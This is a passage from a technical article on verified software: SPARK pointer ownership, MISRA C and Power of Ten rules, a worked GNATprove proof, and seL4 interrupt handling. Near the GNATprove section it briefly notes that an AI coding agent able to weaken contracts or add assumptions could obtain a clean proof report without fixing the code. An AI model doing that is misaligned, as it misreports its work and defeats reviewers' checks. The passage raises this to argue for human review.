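- **Borrowing:** Rust has a detailed system for tracking how long a borrowed reference remains valid. SPARK's simpler rules require the tool to know exactly which object a pointer has borrowed from. A program cannot, for instance, borrow one of two structures depending on a condition.
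- **Swapping:** a SPARK procedure can move data out of a parameter and put something else there before it returns, so it can swap two pointers directly. In Rust, the swap function relies on code outside the language's safety checks.
- **Proving contracts:** Rust's compiler enforces ownership but does not prove functional correctness. Separate tools such as Prusti do that. Dross and Kanig, in *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK*, say that Prusti and SPARK offer similar guarantees for similar annotation work.

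Borrowing also solved a problem with lists. Suppose a loop sets every element of a list to zero, using a pointer Y that moves along the list. If Y took ownership, the program would lose each element as Y moved past it. With borrowing, the whole list returns to its owner after the loop. But a borrower can only move deeper into the structure, so a traversal that would otherwise use a stack of earlier positions to back up must use recursion instead.

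Proving what such a loop does takes extra annotations. The programmer writes a "pledge", a statement about the list that will hold when the borrowing ends, whatever the program does through the borrower before then. Here the pledge is that the elements already passed will be zero and the rest will be whatever Y leads to at that point. Dross and Kanig tried the method on six small examples. Annotations used only for proof, including pledges, made up 3% of the lines in the easiest example and 63% in the hardest, an implementation of red-black trees.

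### Cyclic and shared data

Each middle element of a doubly linked list has pointers to it from both neighbours, so it would need two owners, which SPARK's ownership rules do not allow. According to AdaCore's *Pointer Based Data-Structures in SPARK* (2019), SPARK allows singly linked lists and trees but not doubly linked lists. Rust's ordinary references have the same limitation, and Racordon says in *Who Owns the Contents of a Doubly-Linked List?* that it frustrates many users.

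The restriction would have been a serious problem for seL4, which stores its tree of capabilities as a doubly linked list. The seL4 team could use this structure because they proved invariants about its links by hand. SPARK excludes such structures so that solvers can do more of the proof.

One workaround is to write the structure in full Ada and hide it from the proof tool. AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2013), written before SPARK allowed pointers, shows how to do this for a linked list. The package includes a function that returns the list's contents as an array, and the contracts describe each operation by its effect on that array. SPARK can then verify programs that use the list, but the hidden code becomes part of the trusted computing base unless someone verifies it another way.

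Another workaround is to keep the elements in an array and replace pointers with positions. Element 4 might record that the next element is 7 and the previous one is 2. The array has a single owner, so the code satisfies the ownership rules. But two variables that both hold 7 refer to the same element, so aliasing is again a problem for the proof.

AdaCore's *Handling Aliasing through Pointers in SPARK* (2022) shows how much proof work aliasing can add. The experiment represented memory as one map from addresses to objects, so that lists could share elements. The contract for every procedure that changed memory then had to specify which parts stayed the same. The contract for appending one list to another also had to define which elements each list could reach and require that the two lists had none in common. The proof needed six lemmas, all requiring induction, that SPARK's solvers could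 not prove automatically. With ordinary pointers, SPARK can show that an append procedure is memory-safe without a contract or extra proof code.

Some of the extra work came from implementing the pointers as a library instead of building them into the tool. But AdaCore expects that with built-in support, users would still have to write the definitions of reachability, the statements about unchanged memory and some of the lemmas. The approach may still be worthwhile for a small component that needs shared data.

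### Banning heap allocation in C

Coding standards for critical C programs usually restrict the heap, the area from which a program requests memory while it runs. MISRA C, a standard that began in the car industry, forbids heap allocation altogether, while the C standard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory forbids it only after initialisation. Allocating at startup lets a program set its buffer sizes from its configuration, and if there is too little memory, the system fails before it begins its real work.

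These bans prevent several kinds of failure:

- **Exhaustion:** a request can fail because the program has used up the heap, perhaps after a slow leak that no short test would reveal.
- **Fragmentation:** suppose a program fills a 100 KB heap with ten blocks of 10 KB, then frees every second block. Half the heap is free, but a request for 20 KB fails because no two free blocks are adjacent.
- **Unpredictable timing:** the time needed to find a suitable block can depend on every earlier request and release, which makes it hard to guarantee that a program meets its deadlines.

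A ban on heap allocation also removes the need to track which heap memory is in use, but it does not prevent aliasing. The function add_twice allocates no memory, yet it still returns 12 when both pointers point to the same global variable. Proving functional correctness in a C project therefore requires further restrictions on pointers or explicit conditions stating that they point to separate memory.

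The main drawback of forbidding heap allocation is that a system can need more memory. Without a heap, it needs the sum of the peak requirements of all its components, according to work on CHERIoT, a platform for small devices that supports safe reuse of memory. If one component needs 60 KB only during startup and another needs 50 KB only afterwards, the system must reserve 110 KB. With a shared heap, 60 KB could be enough.

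Programs that must create and discard objects often use a pool, a fixed number of equal-sized blocks reserved in advance. Any free block fits any request, so the pool does not fragment, and finding a block can take constant time. The pool can still run out, and a pointer to a released block may later point to another object's data if the block is reused. A tool that only looks for calls to C's standard allocation functions will not find these errors. Proving that the program reuses blocks safely requires an argument like the one for deletion in seL4.

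## Restricting loops, recursion and function calls

Dividing by repeated subtraction always ends, but it can take a long time. With 32-bit inputs, dividing 4,294,967,295 by 1 takes 4,294,967,295 passes through the loop. Long division in binary needs only 32 passes, one for each bit of a:

```
    q := 0
    r := 0
    for i from 31 down to 0 do
        r := 2·r + (bit i of a)
        q := 2·q
        if r ≥ b then
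            r := r − b
            q := q + 1
```

For a = 17 and b = 5, this loop also ends with q = 3 and r = 2. The limit on the number of passes is written in the code, so nobody has to prove separately that the loop stops. If each pass takes at most 20 processor cycles, the whole loop takes at most 640. This upper limit is called the worst-case execution time, and engineers need one for any program that must meet deadlines. To calculate it, they also need a limit on the time for each pass, which depends on the processor and its caches.

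The new loop needs a more complicated invariant, namely that the number formed by the bits read so far equals b·q + r, with 0 ≤ r < b. Fixing the number of passes has made termination and timing easier to prove, but functional correctness slightly harder.

Some loops have no natural limit, such as one that follows a linked list to its end. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006), a short set of rules for safety-critical C, suggests adding a counter to such loops and having the function report an error if the counter passes a preset maximum. Holzmann reverses the rule for loops that should run forever, such as a scheduler's main loop. A tool should be able to prove that these loops cannot end.

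### Call graphs and stack memory

Each function call takes a block of stack memory, called a frame, and releases it when the function returns. Suppose A calls B and B calls C, with frames of 64, 128 and 256 bytes. While C is running, the program needs 64 + 128 + 256 = 448 bytes. A tool can work out the most stack memory a program can need by finding the chain of calls with the largest total.

This works only if no chain of calls leads back to a function already on it. If C can call itself, each further level adds 256 bytes, and there is no limit unless someone proves how deep the recursion can go. If at most ten calls to C can be active at once, the limit is 64 + 128 + 10 × 256 = 2,752 bytes. Without such a proof, a program can crash, as in the server crash that Fonseca and colleagues found in Verdi.

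Holzmann bans recursion and also bans heap allocation after startup. A running program can then claim more memory only on the stack, so an upper limit on stack use is enough to prove that the program stays within its available memory.

The tool also has to determine which functions call which. A call through a pointer, such as handler(event), might run any of several functions, and one of them might call the original function again. Holzmann bans function pointers partly because they can prevent a tool from proving that a program contains no recursion.

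### Side effects and evaluation order

C also does not fix the order of evaluation in the statement a[i] = ++i, which both adds one to i and uses i to choose an array element. Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, reports that such code occurs about once in every 7,000 lines of C. Splitting the statement into i = i + 1 and then a[i] = i leaves one possible order, so a proof has only one case to cover.

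### The Power of Ten

Holzmann worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and complained that most coding standards had well over 100 rules, few of which tools could check thoroughly. The alternative was a list of ten:

1. Use simple control flow, with no goto, no recursion, and no setjmp or longjmp, which let C programs jump out of several functions at once.
2. Give every loop a fixed limit that a tool can easily prove.
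3. Allocate no heap memory after initialisation.
4. Keep functions to about 60 lines.
5. Include an average of at least two assertions per function, to catch conditions that should never occur.
6. Declare data in the smallest possible scope.
7. Check the values that functions return and the parameters they receive.
8. Use the preprocessor, which edits C code before compilation, only to include header files and define simple macros.
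9. Follow no more than one level of pointers, and use no function pointers.
10. Compile with every warning switched on, run a static analyser daily, and get rid of all warnings.

Rule 8 also discourages compiling different code for different settings, because ten on/off settings can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a program. Rule 10 applies even to mistaken warnings, so Holzmann wants the programmer to rewrite correct code if the tool flags it.

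### Control-flow rules in MISRA C

The current edition of MISRA C is MISRA C:2025, according to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*. It has 223 guidelines, of which 22 are mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory (SciTools, *MISRA C 2025*). A project may never depart from a mandatory guideline and must formally justify departing from a required one. The table shows the main rules on control flow and side effects. Its last column comes from *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022), which analyses the 2012 edition.

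| Rule | Content | Category in 2025 | Decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | An expression must give the same result in every permitted evaluation order | Required | No |
| 14.2 | A for loop must be "well-formed" | Required | No |
| 15.1 | Avoid goto | Advisory | Yes |
| 15.2 | Any goto must jump forwards within its function | Required | Yes |
| 16.3 | Every switch clause must end with a break | Required | Yes |
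| 17.2 | No direct or indirect recursion | Required | No |
| 21.4 | Do not use setjmp.h, the header for long jumps | Required | Yes |

Unlike Holzmann's list, MISRA C does not ban function pointers outright or require a fixed limit for every loop. Rule 14.2 is meant to make C's for loop behave like Pascal's, which fixes the maximum number of iterations before the loop starts. Bagnara and colleagues note that no C loop guarantees such a limit and that the MISRA rules don't fully achieve it.

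### What a clean report from a checking tool means

A rule is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether a program complies. A ban on goto is decidable because a tool can find every goto by reading the code. Rules that depend on run-time values, or on whether the program can reach a particular line, are generally undecidable. Bagnara and colleagues count 37 undecidable rules among the 158 in the amended 2012 edition.

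Whether a program obeys the ban on recursion is undecidable, partly because of function pointers and partly because the ban covers only calls that can actually happen. Suppose a function calls itself only when the variable debug_level is above 9. The program complies if it never sets debug_level that high, but no tool can determine for every program whether such a call can happen.

A correct tool reports a violation of a decidable rule exactly when there is one, but for an undecidable rule it must sometimes return "don't know". Bagnara and colleagues warn that several tools never return this result. Some report nothing in cases they cannot decide, so a clean report does not establish compliance. Others report every such case, which makes a clean report reliable but can produce many false alarms. An assessor therefore needs to know how the tool handles these cases.

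The assessor also needs to know how much code the tool examined. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (2020) explains that MISRA separates rules that a tool can check one source file at a time from those that require checking the whole system. A chain of recursive calls can run through several files, so checking each file separately could miss it.

Holzmann's loop rule avoids doubt about whether a loop complies by counting it as a violation whenever the tool cannot prove its limit. Recursion could have a similar rule. Bagnara and colleagues point out that a rule banning function pointers and all recursive calls, including unreachable ones, would be decidable. For programs that need function pointers, they suggest using types to prevent a call through a pointer from leading back to its caller.

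Human reviewers cannot confirm compliance with some rules either. MISRA's rule against dead code forbids any operation that could be removed without changing the program's behaviour. Bagnara and colleagues argue that proving compliance is practically impossible, because it would require comparing the program's behaviour on every input with that of every version that lacks some of its operations.

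Code can comply fully with a coding standard and still be incorrect. If the long-division loop tested r > b instead of r ≥ b, it would still make exactly 32 passes and use no recursion or function pointers, but dividing 10 by 5 would give quotient 1 and remainder 5. The control-flow rules make the loop easier to analyse, but only a proof against the division contract would rule out this error.

### Control flow in seL4

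For seL4, Klein and colleagues chose restrictions to suit their proof tools. They excluded calls through function pointers, goto, and switch cases that fall through into the next one. The C code can still pass a function's address to assembly code, for instance to install exception handlers. Isabelle automatically proves the conditions that limit side effects in expressions.

The published exclusions do not include recursion or unbounded loops. The team instead proved that every kernel call finishes, though this does not show how long a call takes. Klein and colleagues report that almost all kernel operations are short and have a bounded running time, but that the cleanup needed to destroy an object has no such bound. The kernel therefore does this cleanup in stages and records its progress, so that it can respond to interrupts between stages.

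### Recursion in SPARK

AdaCore explains that SPARK expressions must be free of side effects, except that a call to a function the programmer has marked as having side effects may appear alone on the right of an assignment. SPARK also forbids backward goto statements, because they can create loops that the proof tool would not recognise.

Ordinary SPARK functions must terminate whenever their precondition holds. The proof tool relies on this when it assumes a function's contract is true. A function that never returns satisfies any postcondition, even an impossible one such as "the result is greater than itself", and a solver that assumes an impossible postcondition can prove anything.

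Early versions of SPARK banned recursion. Current versions allow it, and programmers can supply a variant to prove that the recursion ends. A variant is a quantity that gets smaller with every recursive call and cannot keep shrinking forever. The function below finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

```ada
function GCD (A, B : Natural) return Natural is
  (if B = 0 then A else GCD (B, A mod B))
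with Subprogram_Variant => (Decreases => B);
```

The variant is B. The function calls itself only when B is above zero, and it passes A mod B, the remainder after dividing A by B, as the new value of B. The tool must therefore prove one condition:

- If A ≥ 0 and B > 0, then 0 ≤ A mod B < B.

This is true of any remainder, so the recursion must end for the same reason as the repeated-subtraction loop. Starting from GCD (48, 18), B takes the values 18, 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6.

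The variant shows only that B falls by at least one with each call, which would allow about two billion nested calls for the largest 31-bit value. Comparing three successive values of B (b₀, b₁ and b₂) gives a much lower stack limit. The last of these, b₂, is the remainder after dividing b₀ by b₁. If b₁ is at most half of b₀, then b₂ is less than half of b₀ because it is smaller than b₁. If b₁ is more than half of b₀, then b₂ = b₀ − b₁, which is also less than half of b₀. B therefore falls by more than half every two calls. Starting below 2³¹, it must reach zero within 62 further calls, so the stack never holds more than 63 frames, or 2,016 bytes at 32 bytes each.

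A ban on recursion would have made this calculation unnecessary, though it would have required rewriting the function as a loop. That is easy here but harder for programs that work on trees, where recursion matches the shape of the data.

### Evidence on whether the rules reduce faults

Coding standards are also meant to prevent bugs, but the evidence that they do is weaker. Hatton checked seven commercial packages, totalling about 135,000 lines, against the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C. The packages included an engine management system and a satellite communication system. Hatton estimated that the 2004 edition produced about 35 false alarms for every real fault, and argued that enforcing all of its rules could make software worse.

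The argument assumes that a tool reports f real faults and g false alarms, that programmers rewrite the code in every case, and that each rewrite has probability p of introducing a new fault. The program then starts with f faults and ends with p(f + g). Hatton takes p = 0.15 from a 1984 study by Adams and estimates that C code typically contains about 8 detectable faults per 1,000 lines. If the tool also reported 280 false alarms, the rewrites would replace those 8 faults with 0.15 × 288, or about 43, new ones.

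That result is probably far too pessimistic. Adams's figure comes from attempts to correct faults, whereas some of the noisiest MISRA rules require changes as simple as adding braces around the body of an if statement. In Hatton's model, enforcing the rules reduces faults if fewer than 1 in 36 rewrites introduces a new fault. The model also has little bearing on new code that programmers write to the standard from the start.

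Boogerd and Moonen looked at where faults occurred in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008) and *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults Within and Across Software Versions* (2009). They studied two projects at the chip company NXP whose developers had not been following MISRA C. For each violation of the 2004 edition, they checked whether developers later changed or deleted the line containing it while fixing a reported fault. They compared each rule's success rate at identifying such lines with that of picking lines at random.

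| | 2008 study | 2009 study |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Driver for a mobile TV card | Component of a TV platform |
| Versions examined | 214 | About 40 |
| Rules with at least one violation | 72 | 88 |
| Rules that beat random selection | 9 | 10 |
| Single-exit violations on faulty lines | 2% of 402 | None of 591 |
| Recursion violations on faulty lines | No violations found | None of 18 |

In the 2008 study, 17% of all lines were involved in a fix, so the rule that a function should have a single exit did much worse than chance. Some of the successful rules may have succeeded by chance, since testing 72 rules at the usual 5% significance level could produce three or four false successes. Boogerd and Moonen say that only one rule succeeded in both projects, but their published figures show two. One requires function prototypes, and the other limits side effects by discouraging mixing ++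 or -- with other operators. The evidence for the second rule is thin. In the first project, 10 of its 36 violations were on faulty lines, as were 4 of the 15 violations in files that developers changed during the second project.

These results are a good reason not to treat the number of MISRA violations as a measure of how faulty a program is. They are much weaker evidence about the ban on recursion, because only 5 of the 18 recursion violations were in files that developers changed, and the others could not have matched a fix. The method also would not detect the ban's main benefit, which is that a tool can calculate a stack limit and rule out overflows that testing may never trigger.

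The case for the single-exit rule is weaker. Holzmann did not adopt it because returning early after an error is sometimes simpler. According to Qt, a software company, MISRA C:2025 no longer requires it, although safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 still encourage similar practices.

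## Proving a program in SPARK, step by step

SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, checks Ada code against its contracts and looks for possible run-time errors. AdaCore's *SPARK Tutorial* demonstrates the procedure on a function that searches ten numbers for a given value. The function should return True and the first position that holds the value, or False if no position does. The tutorial deliberately starts with a faulty version:

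```ada
type Index is range 1 .. 10;
type Element is new Integer;
type Arr is array (Index) of Element;

function Search (A : Arr; Val : Element; At_Index : out Index)
  return Boolean
is
   Pos : Index := A'First;       -- 1
begin
   while Pos < A'Last loop       -- A'Last is 10
      if A (Pos) = Val then
         At_Index := Pos;
         return True;
      end if;
      Pos := Pos + 1;
   end loop;
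   return False;
end Search;
```

### Checking the subset and the data flow

The programmer marks the code with SPARK_Mode, and GNATprove checks that it uses only features SPARK permits. GNATprove rejects the function Search because At_Index is an "out" parameter, so calling the function would change a variable as a side effect. AdaCore's solution is to return a record containing both the answer, Found, and the position, At_Index.

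Flow analysis then follows the paths through the code without considering the values of variables. It finds that the function returns a record with no value for At_Index when the search fails. SPARK forbids this, although Ada allows it. AdaCore fixes the error by declaring the record so that At_Index exists only when Found is true. A dummy value would also pass the check, but a caller could mistake it for a real position.

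### Writing and testing the contract

The contract has a precondition, a postcondition and three cases:

```ada
Pre  => Val >= 0,
Post => (if Search'Result.Found then
           A (Search'Result.At_Index) = Val),
Contract_Cases =>
  (A (1) = Val =>
     Search'Result.At_Index = 1,
   A (1) /= Val and then Value_Found_In_Range (A, Val, 2, 10) =>
     Search'Result.Found,
   (for all J in Arr'Range => A (J) /= Val) =>
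     not Search'Result.Found);
```

Search'Result is the record that the function returns, and "/=" means "is not equal to". The postcondition alone is too weak, because a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. The cases rule out such a function. For each call, exactly one condition to the left of an arrow must hold, and the statement to the right of that arrow must then be true of the result.

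Ada programs can check contracts while they run, which helps to find mistakes in the contracts themselves. AdaCore's first draft of the contract for a search left out the condition "A (1) /= Val" in the second case. When a test searched for 1 in the array (1, 5, 3, 8, 8, 2, 0, 1, 0, 4), the program stopped with an error because 1 is at positions 1 and 8, so two cases applied at once.

With that corrected, the test program passes. It searches for 1, which is present, and 6, which is absent. These two searches achieve full coverage by all the common measures, including the one used in avionics, but miss the fault in the code. A search for 4, the last element, would have revealed it.

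### Finding the fault by proof

GNATprove can already prove that Search causes no run-time errors and satisfies its postcondition. To prove the contract cases, it needs a loop invariant, which AdaCore places just before the line that increases Pos. Written out in full, the invariant is:

```ada
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (Pos in 1 .. 10 and then
   (for all J in 1 .. Pos => A (J) /= Val));
```

The invariant is that Val does not occur at any position examined so far. GNATprove uses it to summarise all earlier passes through the loop, so the proof cannot use any fact missing from the invariant. AdaCore's first attempt left out the range of Pos, and GNATprove could no longer prove that Pos + 1 stayed within the limits of its type. AdaCore gave Pos a type with a wider range and added the limits on Pos to the invariant.

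One check still fails, for the second contract case. Let v be the value of Val, and let p be the value of Pos when the program last reached the invariant. In simplified form, the verification condition for an unsuccessful search is:

```
If    1 ≤ p ≤ 10                                    (invariant)
and   A(j) ≠ v for every j from 1 to p              (invariant)
and   p + 1 ≥ 10                                    (the loop has ended)
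and   A(1) ≠ v, and A(k) = v for some k from 2 to 10  (second case)
then  Found = True
```

An unsuccessful search sets Found to False, so the condition can be true only if the four lines above the conclusion contradict one another. They do not, because all four hold if p = 9 and v occurs only at position 10. The loop stops before it examines the last element, so it misses v in this case.

Changing "Pos < A'Last" to "Pos <= A'Last" fixes the program. The third line then becomes p + 1 > 10, so p must be 10. The second line now implies that v occurs nowhere in the array, which contradicts the fourth line, and GNATprove proves the check. AdaCore also adds a loop variant stating that Pos increases on every pass, to prove that the loop ends.

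The contract still does not require the *first* matching position. In the test array, 8 occurs at positions 4 and 5, and either would satisfy the contract. Adding a clause that no position before At_Index holds Val would fix this. *A Practical Introduction to Formal Development and Verification of High-Assurance Software* (Brosgol and Rogers, 2019) gives a similar example of a sorting procedure whose postcondition requires only that the numbers end up in order. A procedure that replaced every number with zero would satisfy that postcondition, so the contract must also require the result to be a rearrangement of the original numbers.

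### From code to solver

GNATprove first translates SPARK into WhyML, a smaller language with simpler types and control flow. GNATprove also adds a check wherever SPARK's rules require one, for example against overflow or division by zero. A second program then turns the WhyML code into verification conditions for SMT solvers.

Schanda, in *GNATprove*, illustrates the translation with a function that returns A + 1 if A < B and B − 1 otherwise. The inputs and the result must lie between 0 and 2,147,483,647. The two important conditions are:

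- If A < B and B ≤ 2,147,483,647, then A + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647.
- If A ≥ B and B ≥ 0, then B − 1 ≥ 0.

The first is always true. To test the second, the tool uses a solver to look for values that satisfy A ≥ B, B ≥ 0 and the opposite of the conclusion, B − 1 < 0. A = 0 and B = 0 satisfy all three, so the function has a bug. If no such values existed, the condition would be proved.

GNATprove normally checks one subprogram at a time, using only the contracts of the subprograms it calls. Brosgol and Rogers's slides include a function Incr that adds one to a number and requires the number to be below the largest integer. The program starts with K = 0 and calls K := Incr (K) twice. GNATprove accepts the first call but not the second, because Incr has no postcondition and so its contract allows any integer as the result. If Incr has the postcondition that the result is N + 1, where N is the input,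 GNATprove accepts both calls.

Some exceptions save the programmer work. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains that GNATprove can analyse a simple local subprogram that has no contract as if its code were written at the point of the call. GNATprove can also unroll some short loops.

Because subprograms are checked separately, a programmer can rewrite the body of Search without invalidating the proofs of its callers, as long as the contract stays the same. Separate checking depends on SPARK's restrictions. If aliasing or hidden side effects were possible, a call could change variables that its contract did not mention.

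### When a proof fails

GNATprove can fail to prove a check even when the code is correct. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists possible causes: an incorrect assertion, a missing contract or invariant, a limitation in GNATprove's model of the language, too little time, or a solver that cannot find the proof.

The error message often helps. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (Moy, 2021) describes a procedure that blanks out a string by looping from 1 to its length. GNATprove warns that the index could be invalid and gives a counterexample in which the string starts at position 2. Ada allows such strings, so this is a real bug. When Moy corrects the loop and adds a postcondition, GNATprove reports that it cannot prove the postcondition and suggests a loop invariant that mentions the string. But some counterexamples could never occur in a real run and result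 from a solver's limits or a missing annotation.

If the annotations look complete, the programmer can allow more time or try more solvers. At the lowest proof level, each solver call has only one second. Time limits also make results depend on the speed of the computer. For *SPARKNaCl*, a cryptographic library, Chapman (2020) limits the number of solver steps instead, so that the proofs should give the same results on every machine. Properties that involve multiplication, division or floating-point arithmetic are often difficult to prove, and the programmer may have to supply a lemma, an intermediate result that GNATprove proves separately.

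A programmer can also dismiss an unproved check. The instruction "pragma Annotate" records a justification for accepting it. "Pragma Assume" is riskier, because GNATprove accepts the stated assumption without proof and uses it to prove later checks. In the faulty version of Search, adding this line after the loop would allow every contract case to pass:

```ada
pragma Assume (A (A'Last) /= Val);
```

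An assessor should therefore look for both justified checks and assumptions. AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* explains that the results table counts checks justified with Annotate in a separate column. Assumptions do not appear in that column, but GNATprove's machine-readable output lists their locations.

A person needs to review changes to contracts and assumptions, especially when AI systems write the code. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI coding agents write SPARK programs and repair them using errors from GNATprove and tests. An agent that is also allowed to weaken contracts or add assumptions could get a clean report without fixing anything.

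### Choosing an assurance level

AdaCore names its five levels of assurance after materials. Each includes the guarantees of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds | Main cost | Why stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | Rewriting code, especially code with many pointers | A temporary stage that separates out the code needing closer review |
| Bronze | No uninitialised reads, harmful aliasing or unintended access to global variables | Dealing with false alarms | Cheap to maintain, so it suits most of a program |
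| Silver | No run-time errors, except running out of memory | Some contracts and loop invariants | AdaCore's default for critical software |
| Gold | Proof of chosen safety or security properties | Contracts written by trained developers | Concentrates effort on the most important properties |
| Platinum | Proof of all functional requirements | Extensive contracts and probably manual proof | Justified only for small, highly critical parts |

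The faulty version of Search could have reached Silver, because it never reads outside the array. GNATprove runs the same way at Silver and Gold, but the levels differ in what the programmer asks it to prove.

According to AdaCore, solvers typically prove 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically. In a program with 100,000 checks, that would leave 2,000 to 5,000 for people to resolve. Once these are resolved, developers can compile the program without run-time checks, which usually add around 10% to its running time.

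Platinum can take far more work. SPARK's developers report that for one library of red-black trees, a kind of search tree, the contracts were twice as long as the code, and the extra code needed only for the proof was five times as long.

### What a SPARK proof assumes

The chip company NVIDIA uses SPARK and has published its development process. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* matches each of the tool's documented assumptions to a step in that process. The table shows some of these matches.

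| GNATprove assumes that | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|
| Justifications and added assumptions are correct | Peer review |
| Memory does not run out | Separate checks of stack use, and no heap allocation in subprograms that must return |
| The compiler and GNATprove use the same settings | Both read them from one project file |
| Floating-point arithmetic follows the IEEE 754 standard | A ban on floating-point arithmetic |
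| Values read from hardware addresses are valid | Peer review wherever developers suppress the tool's warning |
| Ada code outside SPARK obeys its contracts | Peer review |
| Code in other languages obeys its contracts | Responsibility passes to the software's architects |

Contracts on external code need particular care because GNATprove accepts them without analysing the code. Suppose a C function's contract specifies a position from 1 to 10, but the function returns 11. SPARK code that uses the result could then read outside an array despite a complete proof, and nothing would stop it if developers had also removed the run-time checks. NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* requires a written reason for any Ada subprogram body outside SPARK and keeps run-time checks on in those bodies.

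As with other proofs about source code, the compiler, the processor and the proof tools must also be correct. Chapman had to rework the SPARKNaCl proofs using two other solvers after learning that Alt-Ergo 2.3.0, one of the original solvers, had a soundness problem.

### Industrial results

Most of the published evidence comes from people who develop or sell SPARK. Praxis, which then owned the SPARK tools, built Tokeneer for the US National Security Agency to test whether formal methods were practical for secure systems. Tokeneer uses biometric data to control access to a secure room. It has about 10,000 lines of code and took 260 person-days to develop.

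In 2010 Yannick Moy and Angela Wallenburg, who worked for SPARK's suppliers, examined Tokeneer with other analysis tools and focused code reviews. They found 20 new problems, about half of which could have made the system fail. Only two of these defects were in the SPARK code, and the others were in supporting Ada code that nobody had formally verified. This suggests that the proofs helped, although the two parts did different jobs and the comparison was not controlled.

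A much larger example is iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict flight paths and detect conflicts. It entered service at the Swanwick control centre in 2011. SPARK's developers report that iFACTS has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK code and that proving the absence of run-time errors involved over 120,000 verification conditions. This shows that Silver is feasible for a large system, but the figures don't measure how many defects the proofs prevented.

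AdaCore also reports that Capgemini Engineering proved that all the code in some UK military projects was free of run-time errors. The company checked contracts during integration testing and dropped unit testing.

The process documents from NVIDIA, a SPARK customer, set a target of no errors, warnings or unresolved check messages for each subprogram. They describe what engineers must do but do not report defect rates or compare the cost with that of other methods.

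The most detailed evidence on speed comes from SPARKNaCl. It reimplements TweetNaCl, a very compact C library, with a complete proof that it has no run-time errors and that it satisfies some correctness properties. Chapman, who formerly led the SPARK design team, compiled both libraries with the same compiler and measured how long each took to sign a 256-byte message on a small RISC-V processor.

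At first, SPARK was slightly slower than C at -O2, a commonly used optimisation level. *Performance analysis and tuning of SPARKNaCl* describes how Chapman then improved the SPARK code and applied the same changes to the C code where possible. After that, C was faster at every level tested. One reason was that SPARKNaCl performed 24,564 operations per signature to tidy up large numbers, against 10,240 in TweetNaCl, because Chapman had not proved that fewer would be enough.

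AdaCore's *Doubling the Performance of SPARKNaCl (again...)* (2021) describes the next round of optimization. Each 256-bit number occupied 128 bytes, although 32 were enough. Storing the numbers more compactly cut the time for a signature from 57.82 to 27.43 million processor cycles at -O2, which made SPARKNaCl faster than the best TweetNaCl result. The two main changes took about five hours and two hours, including updating the proofs.

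Chapman did not make these last changes to the C library, so the final figures do not show that SPARK is inherently faster. The changes were subtle, and Chapman was not confident making them without GNATprove to check them. In this case, the proof initially made the code slower but later made a large optimisation safe enough to attempt.

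## Avoiding or controlling concurrency in a verified kernel

Suppose two processor cores each add one to a shared counter that starts at zero. Each core loads the counter, adds one and stores the result. These six steps can happen in 20 orders, but the counter ends at 2 in only two of them, when one core finishes before the other starts. In the other 18, one addition is lost.

The number of these orders, called interleavings, grows quickly. Two threads of ten steps each have 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 interleavings, the number of ways to choose which ten of the twenty positions hold the first thread's steps. A third thread of the same length raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

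A proof can cover every interleaving of threads without examining each one. In a method that Susan Owicki and David Gries published in 1976, the programmer states what is true before each step of a thread, then proves that no step of another thread can make it false. For two threads of ten steps, this adds about 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 conditions that a sequential proof does not need. Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* describes a project that extended this method and a related one, using a multicore version of seL4 as a test case. The number of conditions still grows with the product of the threads' lengths, so most designers of verified kernels try to prevent interleaving before reasoning about it.

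### How seL4 handles interrupts

The verified seL4 kernel runs on one core, where interleaving comes mainly from device interrupts. Klein and colleagues use the code sequence A; X; B to explain why interleaving makes verification harder. If the kernel can switch to other work at X, then A must leave the state that the other work relies on, and the other work must leave the state that B relies on. Each point where the kernel can pause adds to what must be proved.

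Many kernels give each thread its own kernel stack, so they can suspend a thread halfway through a system call and keep the state of the unfinished call on that stack. The seL4 kernel has a single stack and treats each system call, fault or interrupt as an event. It normally keeps interrupts switched off and finishes one event before it starts the next.

A few operations take too long for this. At chosen points in them, the kernel checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it does the following:

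1. It returns from all its nested function calls to the boundary between kernel and user program, and leaves a record of the unfinished operation in the program's saved registers.
2. It handles the interrupt as a new event.
3. It restarts the operation and checks all its preconditions again.

No C function ever resumes in the middle after an interrupt. The C code therefore keeps its ordinary sequential meaning, and the existing proof methods still apply, as von Tessin points out in *Towards High-Assurance Multiprocessor Virtualisation* (2010).

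An operation that restarted from the beginning after each interruption might never finish. For long deletions, the kernel therefore records its progress in the last capability to the object, which it turns into a "zombie", and the restarted deletion continues from that point. Because the record is in kernel memory, a program cannot corrupt the deletion by changing its registers. If another thread tries to delete the same object, it continues the cleanup instead of waiting for the first thread.

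### The price in interrupt delay

Adding polling points shortens the time an interrupt waits but creates more intermediate states for the proof to cover. Blackham, Shi and Heiser studied this trade-off in *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel* (2012). They put the achievable worst case with polling at tens or hundreds of thousands of cycles, whereas many real-time kernels accept interrupts almost anywhere and respond within tens or hundreds of cycles.

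They reduced seL4's longest system call from 3,851 to 332 microseconds, partly by adding polling points and partly by changing algorithms. Two of the changes show what this does to a proof:

- **Creating several objects at once:** the kernel used to mark a whole region of memory as allocated and then set up the objects in it. An interruption partway through would have left allocated memory without valid objects. The new version allocates, sets up and records one object, then polls. This broke an invariant about the alignment of free memory, and repairing the proof took about nine person-months.
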